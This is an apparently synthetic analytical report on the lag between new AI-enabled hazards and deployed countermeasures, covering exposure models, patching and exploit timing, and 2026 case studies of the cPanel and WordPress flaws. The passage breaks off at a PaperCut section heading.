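# Lags between new AI hazards and deployed countermeasures

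## What a countermeasure lag is and how it is measured

A countermeasure lag is the time from when a new way of causing harm becomes usable to when a defence protects the people exposed to it. Such lags are much older than computers. Road deaths rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century and began to fall only around 1970. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits the decline to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The same problem arises faster with AI, because models gain new abilities within months and some of those abilities help people do damage.

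In this report, a hazard is a way of causing harm that has become possible, whether or not anyone has used it. A countermeasure is anything that prevents or limits that harm, such as a software update, a filter on a chatbot, a vaccine, or a rule that requires websites to take down an image.

If a hazard is usable before its countermeasure is in place, harm accumulates in between, so the delay adds to the total. For example, if two countries face the same hazard and end up with the same defence, the one that gets it a year later will suffer more harm.

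A lag leads to harm only if somebody has both the means and the wish to use the hazard during the gap, and the protections already in place are too weak to stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about AI as a whole. The gap widens when capability grows faster than the means of controlling it, but existing safeguards may still have margin to spare. A gap that has stopped widening may already be dangerous. A long lag is therefore a reason to look for harm, but showing that harm occurred requires separate evidence.

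National-security analysts use the term "measure-countermeasure dynamic" for attack and defence developing in response to each other. Christopher Mouton and Caleb Lucas apply it to AI in RAND's *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (2023). They argue that policy "will almost always lag the state of technology" because nobody can predict which threats a technology will produce. They recommend acting in sequence: applying existing policies now to the problems they fit, working on the problems that have no solution yet, and continuing to study the threats still taking shape. They argue from general experience and measure no lags, and "almost always" allows for some defences to arrive first.

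### Six dates

On the attacker's side, the first date is the day the hazard becomes possible: someone, somewhere, could now do the thing. Next comes the day it reaches a person willing to use it. The last is the day that person does. ("Attacker" is a loose word here, since careless people cause harm too.)

The first two dates can be far apart, since a laboratory may have a model that can plan a break-in to a computer network long before any criminal has one like it. For AI, that interval seems to be short. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* puts the gap between the most advanced capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Some researchers want defenders to deliberately use this interval, which Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls an adaptation buffer.

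Having a tool is also different from using it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) separately records the date when code for exploiting a software flaw first becomes public and the date of the first public evidence of an attack using it. The two are only loosely linked, because attackers never exploit many of the flaws with public exploit code, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

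The defender's dates mark the ends of three stages: detection (someone notices that a countermeasure is necessary), development (someone makes it) and deployment (it gets into use). Computer security has long used this sequence. The CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, a manual on reporting and publicising software flaws, describes almost the same stages, in which people must find the flaw, change the code, then distribute and install the change. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring built a similar formal model in 2021, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) lists its six events. Three concern the repair (the vendor knows of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed) and three concern the danger (the public knows of the flaw, a method of attack is public, someone has observed attacks).

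The six dates need not fall in a fixed order. If somebody forecasts a hazard well, detection can come before the hazard exists, and the lag may shrink to zero. Detection can also come long after the first attack. At this stage, governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. Rules made early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves people unprotected.

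It also matters who detects the hazard. A software company may know about a flaw for months before anyone outside does. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), every regulation that reaches software vendors takes effect only after a third party observes an attack, even if the vendor already knew about the flaw. The detection date in public records can therefore be much later than the true one.

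### Choosing the start and the end

An invented case shows how much depends on which dates one picks. Suppose a bank lets customers log in by telephone with their voice.

On 1 March 2024 a university team shows that an AI model can copy a voice well enough to fool the system. On 1 September a gang of fraudsters obtains a free model that does the same. The gang first empties a customer's account on 10 January 2025, and the bank notices on 20 January. Its supplier finishes a better voice check on 3 February. Customers have to enrol again before the new check works for them. Half have enrolled by 1 September 2025 and 95 percent by 1 September 2026.

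| The clock starts when | Until the fix is finished | Until half the customers have it | Until 95 percent have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the attack becomes possible | 11 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| the gang has the tool | 5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| the first theft occurs | 24 days | 8 months | 20 months |
| the bank notices | 14 days | 7 months | 19 months |

The bank can truthfully say that it solved the problem in two weeks, but the problem had been public for more than two years when customers lost money in the summer of 2026. The countermeasure lag as defined above belongs in the top row, and it ends only when protection reaches the customers. A flaw in this measure is that it includes the first six months, when no thief yet had the tool and so no damage was done. The full lag is the time defenders had to respond, but harm was possible only from September.

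*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that vendors had released a fix before they disclosed the flaw in 242 cases, or 78 percent, on average about 17 days earlier. In the seven cases where a vendor disclosed first, the fix followed after about 40 days on average. Counting from disclosure to fix would suggest that most software flaws have a negative lag. This reflects well on vendors, but the count leaves out the years a flaw may have sat in the code before anyone reported it, and the time users take to install the fix.

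Two further distortions affect almost any such figure. The recorded date of first use is the date of the first detected use, so undetected attacks make attackers look slower than they are. Defenders also seem to have dealt with recent hazards quickly, because the slower countermeasures have not been deployed yet. For example, a dataset that ends in October cannot contain a one-year lag that began that June. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* avoids the second distortion by including a flaw in a given observation window only if the whole window has passed.

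### When a fix exists and people are still unprotected

The table's widest differences are between its columns, because finishing a countermeasure protects nobody by itself. Coverage is the share of exposed systems or people that a countermeasure protects at a given time. It starts at zero on the day the fix is ready and rises at a speed that depends on people who had no part in making it, such as system administrators, clinics and bank customers. Measuring the lag therefore requires a second number, such as the time to 50 or 95 percent coverage.

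Each person or system also has its own exposure window, the period when the hazard is usable but that person or system does not yet have the countermeasure in place. The window closed early for the customer who enrolled in March 2025 and is still open for those who never enrolled.

A fix may not become ready on a single date. The CERT/CC's *Benchmarking MPCVD*, which deals with flaws that affect several vendors, gives the example of a vendor with four affected products that has a fix ready for only two of them. If three vendors share the flaw and only one has heard about it, the lag is counted from a different date for each.

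When a fix has been developed and published, the danger can rise for everyone who has not yet deployed it, because attackers can learn from the announcement or the fix itself where the weakness lies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites 2006 work by Arora and colleagues, which found that disclosure and the release of a patch (a software change that removes a flaw) both increase the frequency of attacks in the short run.

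Sistany thinks this last stage has become the main constraint in software. Automated tools have made flaws easy to find, so organisations accumulate flaws they know about but have not fixed. If he is right, faster detection alone will lengthen the list of known flaws without shortening the time anyone is exposed to them.

Coverage should also count only protection that works. If every copy of a chatbot runs a filter that users can defeat by rewording their requests, the filter is fully installed but provides little coverage.

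### Avoiding, defending, remedying

A hazard usually has several countermeasures, each with its own finishing date, that act at different points between a capability and the damage it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful breakdown of those points. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, a first harm results, and wider consequences follow.

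Interventions at the first two steps change the capability or who can get it. A company might train its model to refuse certain requests, or release it to a few customers before the rest. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation, their main subject, leaves the capability and its spread unchanged and reduces the resulting damage in one of three ways.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get a company's secrets by sending deceptive emails to particular people. In this case, the criminal uses an AI model to write the emails.

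- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company hides its employees' names and contact details, and the state makes punishment credible.
- Defence assumes that the emails arrive and tries to make them fail, through staff training, warnings on suspicious messages, and tight limits on who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy assumes that the thief gets in and limits what follows. One suggestion is to keep some false documents on the server, so that the stolen material misleads whoever buys it.

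Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why restricting a capability is not enough. The first is that capabilities become cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can afford to build a given capability, controlling any one of them achieves less. Second, small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from models whose parameters anyone can download. Third, restriction blocks good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology cannot help a medical student with the subject. Bernardi and colleagues still want capability-modifying interventions to continue, and say explicitly that adaptation does not justify risky releases by developers.

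Of the six dates, restriction mostly postpones the attacker's second, and avoidance acts on the third, the moment of use. Defence and remedy reduce the harm once that moment comes. Each type of countermeasure has its own lag. For example, a bank might refund victims within a week but need two years to replace its login system, so the remedy would cover people whom the defence had not yet reached. A remedy helps less when the harm is hard to reverse, as with a death.

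Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing risks, finding and assessing possible responses, then putting the chosen ones in place and measuring whether they work. These steps correspond closely to detection, development and deployment, except that deployment leads back to detection. This return to detection is needed wherever attackers change their methods in response.

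The framework sorts options without ranking them, and it makes no claim about the merits of the particular measures it lists. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues sorted similar measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock, and found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI-related harms.

### State risk and step risk

Whether a delay matters depends on how the danger relates to time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks when discussing threats to humanity's survival. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises it, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. The standard example is an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 if there is no means of deflection. A step risk comes from a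 single transition, such as switching on the first AI system far more capable than any human, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

The distinction also applies to smaller harms. A server with an unrepaired flaw is in a dangerous state, and each further week gives attackers another chance, so the length of the lag translates fairly directly into risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe total risk as the area under a curve that plots danger against time, so less time at a dangerous level means a smaller area.

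They conclude from this that faster technological progress can make humanity safer, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. But this holds only if hazardous and protective technologies speed up together. In one of their counterexamples, an extreme case of countermeasure lag, safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero.

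A countermeasure to a step risk must be ready when the step is taken. A safeguard that arrives an hour after the transition is as useless for that transition as one that arrives ten years later. If decision-makers can postpone the step until the safeguard works, the lag delays the step but adds no risk from the step itself. Changing the date without improving the safeguard does not make the step safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that bringing a risky experiment forward leaves its probability of disaster unchanged, provided that the risk does not depend on what else is happening at the time.

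Many AI hazards combine step risks and state risks. Releasing a new model is a step, and its developer can test the model beforehand. After release, any harmful help the model can give remains available, so the risk becomes a state. A company that releases a new model every few months takes a new step each time, and the total risk from these steps grows with the number of releases, even if each step is over quickly.

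## How a delay adds to total risk

For a state risk, the damage from a delay builds up day by day. Each day contributes the product of three quantities:

expected harm per system that day = (attack rate per unprotected system) × (share of systems unprotected) × (harm per attack)

The total expected harm per system is the sum of the expected harm on each day since the hazard became usable. Multiplying that by the number of systems gives the total for everyone. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen. A hazard with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million loss has an expected harm of $10,000, even though it will most likely cause no loss.

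The attack rate is the number of successful attacks per day on a typical unprotected system. It stays at zero until the first attacker is ready. It can then rise as tools spread, or fall as attackers lose interest.

The lag affects total risk through the share unprotected, which is 100 percent minus coverage. Slow detection or development keeps that share at 100 percent for longer, while slow deployment makes it fall gradually.

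Harm per attack depends on what the attacker can reach and how well the victim recovers. Remedies such as backups and refunds reduce the harm. It tends to be higher where many connected systems are unprotected, because a criminal who breaks into one machine can often get into others.

The idea is old in computer security. Schneier (2000), in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*, plotted the danger from a software flaw over time and urged defenders to shrink the area under the curve. The curve rises when someone announces the flaw, climbs steeply once an automatic attack tool is public, and falls as people install the patch. Defenders can lower the curve by keeping attack methods from spreading, which reduces the attack rate, or shorten it by patching faster. Schneier doubted that either would work well, because no central authority controls what researchers publish or what administrators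 install. In early 2000, for example, thieves stole credit card details through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software a year and a half after the patch came out.

### The race between patches and exploits

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to attack a system. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the race between exploits and patches, starting from the day a flaw becomes public. Most of their timings come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, so the results describe conditions before AI tools could do much for attackers or defenders.

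The model starts with the time vendors take to write a patch. Lohn and Jackson fitted a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times, in which the share of patches finished t days after disclosure is 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k). The scale λ is 18.2 days, by which time 63 percent of patches are ready, and the shape k is 0.57. Because k is below 1, the chance that an outstanding patch will arrive on a given day falls as time passes, so vendors tend either to repair a flaw promptly or to leave it unpatched for a long time. On this curve, half the patches are ready within about 10 days, but 14 percent are still missing after 60.

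Users then have to install the patch. In the model, 1 in 144 of the remaining unpatched systems installs it each day. Half of the systems have it after about 100 days, but the average is 144 days because some systems take much longer. The study behind this figure did not separate the time to write a patch from the time to install it, so 144 days is probably somewhat too long.

A system is safe only when both stages are over. The model therefore adds the two delays, weighting each possible combination by its probability.

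For the attackers, Lohn and Jackson used a capped power law in which the share of flaws with an exploit after t days is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t). The power of t makes the share rise quickly at first and then more slowly. The exponential factor keeps it below 100 percent, because some flaws never get an exploit. The formula gives about 13 percent after one day and 52 percent after 55 days, and levels off near 80 percent in the second year.

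The share of systems open to attack through a typical flaw is the share of flaws with an exploit multiplied by the share of systems without the patch. It peaks at 41 percent on day 55, when 52 percent of flaws have an exploit and about 78 percent of systems are still unpatched. After a year it falls to 8.5 percent, because most flaws have an exploit by then but few systems remain unpatched.

These figures apply only to the 22 percent of flaws that became public before a patch existed. The other 78 percent had a patch ready on the day of disclosure. For them, the patch-writing time in the equations is zero, which lowers the peak only from 41 to 36 percent.

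Faster installation helps more. Installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about a quarter, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the model. The area under the curve, which matters for total harm, would shrink much more. For a flaw with a patch ready at disclosure, the model's equations give an average of 85 days on which a system is unpatched while an exploit exists. Installing patches five times faster reduces this to 11 days. The drop is more than fivefold because most systems then get the patch while exploits are still rare.

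The model measures only the opportunity for attacks. It leaves out how often attacks happen and how much harm each one does, and an exploit that exists may never be used. It also treats the stages as independent, although a flaw that is easy to repair may also be easy to exploit. Lohn and Jackson offer the model mainly as a way to make people state their assumptions, and do not claim that it gives precise forecasts.

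The exploit curve is the input most likely to be out of date, because attackers have become much faster at producing exploits since Lohn and Jackson's analysis. Lohn and Jackson also ran a case in which exploits appear instantly, and exposure rose markedly.

### Counting exposed days

The timing of the first attack affects how much risk a delay adds. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the average time to exploit, which is the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack and is negative when the attack comes first. This average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest estimate at −7 days.

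These start dates, combined with an average installation time of either 144 days or a fifth of that, give the number of days an average system is both unpatched and under attack.

| First attack | Exposed days if installation takes 144 days on average | Exposed days if it takes 29 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 93 | 3 |
| 1 day before the patch | 145 | 30 |
| 7 days before the patch | 151 | 36 |

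In the bottom row, every system is exposed for the 7 days before the patch comes out and then for the average of 144 days its owner takes to install it, for a total of 151 days. In the top row, 35 percent of systems already have the patch when attacks begin, so they are never exposed. The other 65 percent wait another 144 days on average, so the average exposure across all systems is about 93 days.

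Attackers start 70 days earlier in the bottom row than in the top row, but this adds only 58 days of exposure because many systems were already safe for part of that time. When attacks begin before the patch is available, no system can be patched in advance, so each further day between the first attacks and the patch adds a full day of exposure for every system.

Suppose a company network has 10,000 servers, attackers break into 1 in 10,000 of the exposed servers each day, and each break-in costs $50,000. If each server is exposed for 93 days, the formula gives 93 break-ins and a loss of about $4.7 million. The loss rises to about $7.6 million with 151 days of exposure and falls to $1.8 million with 36 days.

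This calculation assumes that every system is exposed until the patch arrives, with no firewall or other protection. It also assumes a constant attack rate, which is unrealistic. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites 2015 work by Mitra and Ransbotham, who found that disclosure makes attacks happen earlier in a flaw's life. If attacks bunch together in the first weeks, the early days add more risk than the table shows, and the later days add less.

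Averages also hide some of the exposure. If attackers strike half of all flaws 77 days before the patch and the other half 63 days after it, the mean is still 7 days before, but the average exposure is 157 days. If 5 percent of owners never install the patch, every additional 100 days adds an average of 5 exposed days per system, with no upper limit. Some patches also take very long to write. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that very long repair times were far more common than an exponential distribution predicts.

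Past attacks suggest that the first month of delay adds a lot of risk, at least against skilled attackers. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected about 350 campaigns from 2008 to 2020 by 86 "advanced persistent threats", which are expert groups that pursue chosen targets. They then calculated how companies with different update habits would have fared, based on five common Windows programs, including Office and Flash Player. Companies that waited a month before updating would have had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of those that updated at once, and companies that waited three months would have had 9.1 times the odds. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.9 raises a 14 percent chance of compromise to 44 percent.

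Even companies that updated immediately would have been compromised between 14 and 33 percent of the time when attacked, since some attacks came before any update existed. Di Tizio and his co-authors assumed that each campaign continued to the end of the data, which may overstate how long old flaws stayed dangerous. They also found that a company already updating a month or more late could install only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws, about 12 percent of the total, and face roughly the same risk as if it installed every version.

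### When attack and defence both speed up

In practice, the same people repair many flaws, so the lag for one depends on how many others are waiting. In a simple queueing model, flaws arrive at random and a team can repair an average of 10 a week. If 8 arrive each week on average, the average flaw takes half a week from joining the queue to being repaired. With 9 arriving it takes a week, and with 9.9 it takes ten weeks. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

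In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) applies this to the backlog of known flaws that AI tools can create. An overloaded organisation also makes more mistakes when deciding what to repair first, so it may fix trivial flaws before dangerous ones.

Faghani also simulated how break-ins spread through invented networks of 260 systems. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, and with discovery running at eight times its normal rate, the damage score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with connections between systems weakened by 60 percent, and 0.62 with both. Faster repair therefore left less damage than weaker connections in this simulation, although according to the abstract, weakening connections can do more than faster repair in networks with hubs.

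Yun and colleagues modeled what happens when AI speeds up attackers and defenders together. New flaws join a pool of open ones, and each leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. The exploitation rate grows with the size of the pool, while the defenders' patching capacity is fixed. In the base case, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and the defenders can patch 2.5. To represent the effect of AI, the model multiplies selected rates by four.

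| | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits reported | Fewest exploits the inputs allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI on the attack side only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

All the numbers are per unit of time, but Yun and colleagues do not say how long a unit is. The reported exploit figures are also too low for the model's inputs, because in the long run as many flaws must leave the pool as enter it. If 5 arrive and at most 2.5 are patched, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, so the reported 2.06 is impossible. The other two cases have the same problem. The last column corrects the figures to restore this balance, and the three cases stay in the same order. The comparison is therefore useful as an illustration, but not for its exact values.

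With or without AI on both sides, the inputs imply about 100 open flaws at any time, but AI cuts the average lag before a flaw is closed from 20 units of time to 5. Attackers still exploit the same fraction of flaws because they also work four times as fast. The number of exploits per unit of time quadruples because four times as many flaws arrive. Cutting a lag therefore reduces the risk from each flaw only if the lag shrinks by a larger proportion than the time attackers need.

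When only attackers use AI, reported exploitation in the model rises from 2.06 to 13.23, a factor of 6.4. Much of the increase comes from new flaws, which also arrive four times as fast in this case. The rest comes from attackers exploiting 66 percent of flaws, up from 41 percent.

A flaw in this model disappears after its first exploit, whereas real attackers reuse flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) counts every exploit from the flaw's creation until the patch is finished. The number of attackers can also grow in the paper's model, because each active attacker draws in others. Before AI, the attacking population grows at a net rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and the patching queue clears at an effective rate of 0.20. At these rates, attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times.

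Cosandal and colleagues next double the capabilities of both sides. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, the effective patching rate to 1.20 and the discovery rate to only 0.50. Because attackers now multiply faster than defenders find flaws, the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. Most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times, but a few go undiscovered for so long, while the number of attackers keeps growing, that they make the average infinite.

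This result differs from that of the earlier model, in which an equal speed-up left the risk per flaw unchanged, because Cosandal and colleagues do not speed up the arrival of new flaws or the rate at which attackers finish and leave. Doubling those two rates as well brings the answer back to exactly 34, since doubling every rate is the same as changing the unit of time. An equal speed-up therefore leaves risk unchanged only if it applies to every part of the process, and AI is unlikely to speed up every part equally.

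The infinite average also depends on the assumption that attackers multiply without limit. When Cosandal and colleagues assumed instead that interest in a flaw fades with time, the total stayed finite. In both versions, the total depends mainly on the slower of discovery and patching, so spending money to speed up the faster one reduces risk only a little.

None of these models can be used to predict which side AI will help more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

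### When a delay adds little or nothing

The formula multiplies its terms, so a long lag does no damage if nobody exploits the hazard, as is the case with most software flaws. Di Tizio and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which slow updating carried only a limited risk from mass attackers, criminals who target anyone they can reach. These attackers may well keep using old exploits until they stop being profitable. But defenders rarely know in advance which flaws attackers will ignore, so a delay may have been a bad gamble even if it turned out to be harmless.

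A delay adds no risk if the countermeasure is in place before anyone can attack. Faghani defines the exposure window for a flaw as the repair time minus the time attackers need to build an exploit, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. If repair takes 30 days and building an exploit takes 40, the window is zero, and a faster repair would not shrink it. If AI halves the attackers' time to 20 days, the same repair leaves systems exposed for 10 days.

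Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between significant changes to an AI system with the time needed to assess each change and respond. Suppose that a company upgrades its model every two months and takes four to review the safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that slow response alone does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening, or that safeguards have failed. Older protections may already cover a new capability. For example, if the model can only read a database, an upgrade does not let it delete the records. The company can also hold each upgrade back until the review is finished, so that the lag only delays the release. The danger comes from releasing unassessed changes that the existing restrictions do not cover.

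Harm may also have a limit. A thief who has copied a whole customer database gains little from another month of access. In the earlier example, break-ins were rare enough that the total rose almost in proportion to exposed days. That changes if attackers hit a tenth of the exposed servers every day and can damage each server only once. If attacks start 7 days before the patch and installation takes 144 days on average, attackers reach 97 percent of the servers. Installing five times faster removes three quarters of the exposed days, but attackers still reach 87 percent. Against attacks this fast, most of the benefit comes from acting in the first few days.

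Finally, deploying a countermeasure faster does not reduce risk if the countermeasure does not work, since coverage then stays at zero. A countermeasure can also cause harm, which the formula leaves out. For example, software updates sometimes break programs that a business depends on, so companies often delay updates to test them first. The harm prevented by deploying faster should be weighed against the harm caused by skipping the tests.

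Searching for flaws may also do little to reduce risk. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* looked for evidence that software improves as people find and fix its flaws, and could not rule out that new ones keep turning up at a constant rate for years. If so, fixing a flaw barely reduces the number left to find, while disclosing it alerts attackers, and there would be no reason to think that disclosure lowers the total damage from break-ins.

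Lohn and Jackson's work suggests that whether the supply of flaws runs out depends on how people search. In their model, an automated tool that feeds random input to a program finds many flaws early but stops finding new ones within months. Human researchers working for rewards start more slowly but are still finding new flaws ten years later. Quick, exhaustive testing before release could therefore leave fewer flaws to find, whereas a more inventive searcher might keep finding new ones for defenders to fix.

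## Four software flaws of 2026, from discovery to patched systems

Between April and October 2026, serious flaws came to light in four programs that run websites or office networks: cPanel, WordPress, PaperCut and PHP. The public dates show that writing the patch was rarely the slow part. The makers of cPanel and PaperCut each released one within about a day of their first public warning. By then, attackers had been targeting cPanel servers for nine weeks and PaperCut servers for about a day.

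### cPanel: nine weeks of unnoticed attacks

Web-hosting companies use cPanel to manage their servers, and one server can hold the websites, databases and email of hundreds of customers. The cPanel flaw, listed as CVE-2026-41940 in the public CVE catalogue of known software flaws, let an outsider get past the login page and act as the server's owner. According to the trade news site webhosting.today (2026), internet scans found between 1.05 and 1.5 million cPanel servers that attackers could reach.

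MacDonald (2026) published an incident responder's log in *Field Notes* while the attacks were still going on. The log adds exact times for the final days.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Earliest attack attempts seen by the hosting company KnownHost |
| 11 April | First attack in MacDonald's log |
| 28 April, 17:05 | cPanel warns hosting companies |
| 28 April, 21:36 | cPanel releases the patch |
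| 29 April, 19:46 | A working exploit becomes public |
| 30 April | First destructive attacks in MacDonald's log; the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives federal agencies until 3 May to fix their servers |
| 1 May | Attacks using hijacked cPanel servers surge |

The table shows four and a half hours between warning and patch, but how long cPanel had already known about the flaw is disputed. Several hosting companies told their customers that somebody had reported it to cPanel privately before the warning. An industry source told webhosting.today that this report came about two weeks before the warning, and that cPanel first replied that nothing was wrong. KnownHost's chief executive, Daniel Pearson, dates the first attacks to February, long before any such report. The most likely explanation, according to webhosting.today, is that attackers found the flaw on their own, weeks or months before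 the researcher did. cPanel had not publicly addressed the February date when the article appeared.

If the source is right, nobody told the vendor about the flaw for roughly the first 50 of the 64 days before the patch. The other two weeks followed a report that the vendor at first dismissed, and that delay would have been much easier to avoid.

AI helped defenders search cPanel's code, but too late. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers used AI models to find several cPanel flaws, then learned that attackers had already been using one of them for two months.

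Detection took the most time, but most of the visible damage came after the patch. In mid-April, attackers tried the flaw at most about eleven times a day on the servers MacDonald monitored, against a short list of targets, and went no further. The exploit became public 22 hours after the patch. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 146 cPanel servers taking part in malicious activity on 30 April and 15,448 on 1 May. It also found 7,135 servers with signs of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. On the evening of 29 April, attackers took over one customer's newly rented server before the customer had put anything on it.

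According to MacDonald, servers that had defences in place before the exploit came out recorded only attempted attacks. The destructive attacks hit servers that the defences had not yet reached. Which servers were harmed therefore depended largely on a difference of a day or so in deployment.

If cPanel had learned of the flaw in February, its patch would probably have set off the same surge two months sooner, so the nine weeks do not explain the surge. Late detection did allow quieter attackers to do harm that nobody can count. Security scanners had nothing to look for in those weeks, and operators had no reason to check their logs. webhosting.today advises owners to treat any server that was openly reachable at the time as possibly compromised, even if it now has the patch.

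### WordPress: protection ahead of the patch

WordPress runs about a third of all websites. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra model to find a way for an outsider to take over a WordPress site without a password. The search took roughly ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. The flaw, which Searchlight Cyber named wp2shell, was the first of its kind in WordPress's core code for almost a decade.

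Criminals and governments can buy such flaws from brokers. The title of Kues's own account, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), gives the going rate, which is 20,000 times the $25 computing cost. The $25 doesn't include the time and skill Kues needed to decide where to look, steer the model and check what it produced.

Two security companies that run firewalls for WordPress sites, Patchstack and Wordfence, recorded what happened next. Jong's *Ninety minutes* (2026) gives Patchstack's data, and Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) gives a second timeline.

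| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Searchlight Cyber warns its own customers |
| 17 July | WordPress developers add the fix to the public source code, then release the patch about 90 minutes later |
| 17 July, 90 minutes after the release | Patchstack records the first attacks |
| 17 July, 23:42 UTC | Wordfence records its first clear attack |
| 18 July | Mass attacks begin, by Wordfence's count |
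| 20 July | Searchlight Cyber publishes the full details |
| 21 July | Attackers begin to exploit a gap in the early firewall rules |

Nobody could have tested and installed an update by hand on millions of sites in 90 minutes, but two other measures protected most of them. WordPress's security team had told hosting companies and content-delivery networks (which pass traffic between websites and their visitors) about the flaw in advance, so they could block attacks before they reached sites. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that this covered the "vast majority" of sites before the patch came out. The team also forced the update onto affected sites wherever it could.

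The evidence on how many sites the forced update reached, and how quickly, is indirect. WordPress VIP (2026), a host for large organisations, announced on 17 July that it had updated every site it ran on version 7.0.1. Wordfence expected most affected sites to be safe soon. Searchlight Cyber wrote that a significant share updated immediately and that millions remained vulnerable. Patchstack had blocked more than 65,000 attacks by 22 July, all of them on sites that still lacked the patch, because it turns on its rule only for sites with a vulnerable version.

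Some hosts took longer. The Japanese company Xserver updated its affected customers' sites around 31 July, two weeks after the patch, but did not announce this until 24 August (山本, 2026, *エックスサーバー、wp2shell対応で顧客のWordPressを更新*). Canadian Web Hosting ran a programme to scan and patch thousands of installations on its shared servers.

General surveys of WordPress versions are a poor guide to how many sites were protected from this flaw. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found 14 percent of visible sites on the latest patch in early July, before the flaw was public. *20i finds 88% of WordPress sites running outdated software as attacks rise* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the hosting company 20i examined 44 million sites in September and found 88 percent running outdated software. The similar figures don't mean that the forced update changed nothing, because an outdated site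 could still be safe from this attack. Versions older than 6.8 never contained the flaw, and three more WordPress releases had followed by late August, so a site that took the July patch and nothing since would count as outdated in September.

Attackers made millions of attempts, but the damage seems to have been small. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts, counting only customers who pay for its newest firewall rules. Yet the company's repair team did not see the surge in compromised sites that usually follows a flaw this serious. Wordfence credits the forced updates, the advance work with hosts, and the discovery of the flaw only two core releases after it entered the code.

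Much of the traffic also only checked whether sites were vulnerable. In *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, Ullrich (2026) reports that the attempts seen on decoy servers tested for the flaw but did not include a working attack. Only three of the more than 1,500 internet addresses seen by Patchstack attempted the full takeover. However, Wordfence's finding is based on its own customers and their requests for help, and attackers who get in can erase their traces, so some break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

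Deployment took the most time, but a temporary countermeasure had already cut the exposure window to almost nothing for most sites. However, Jong found that nearly all the firewall rules published in the first hours, including Patchstack's own, had the same gap, and attackers were using it by 21 July. Wordfence gave its paying customers a rule on the day of the patch but scheduled the same rule for free users 30 days later, on 16 August.

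### PaperCut: 440 servers broken into after the warning

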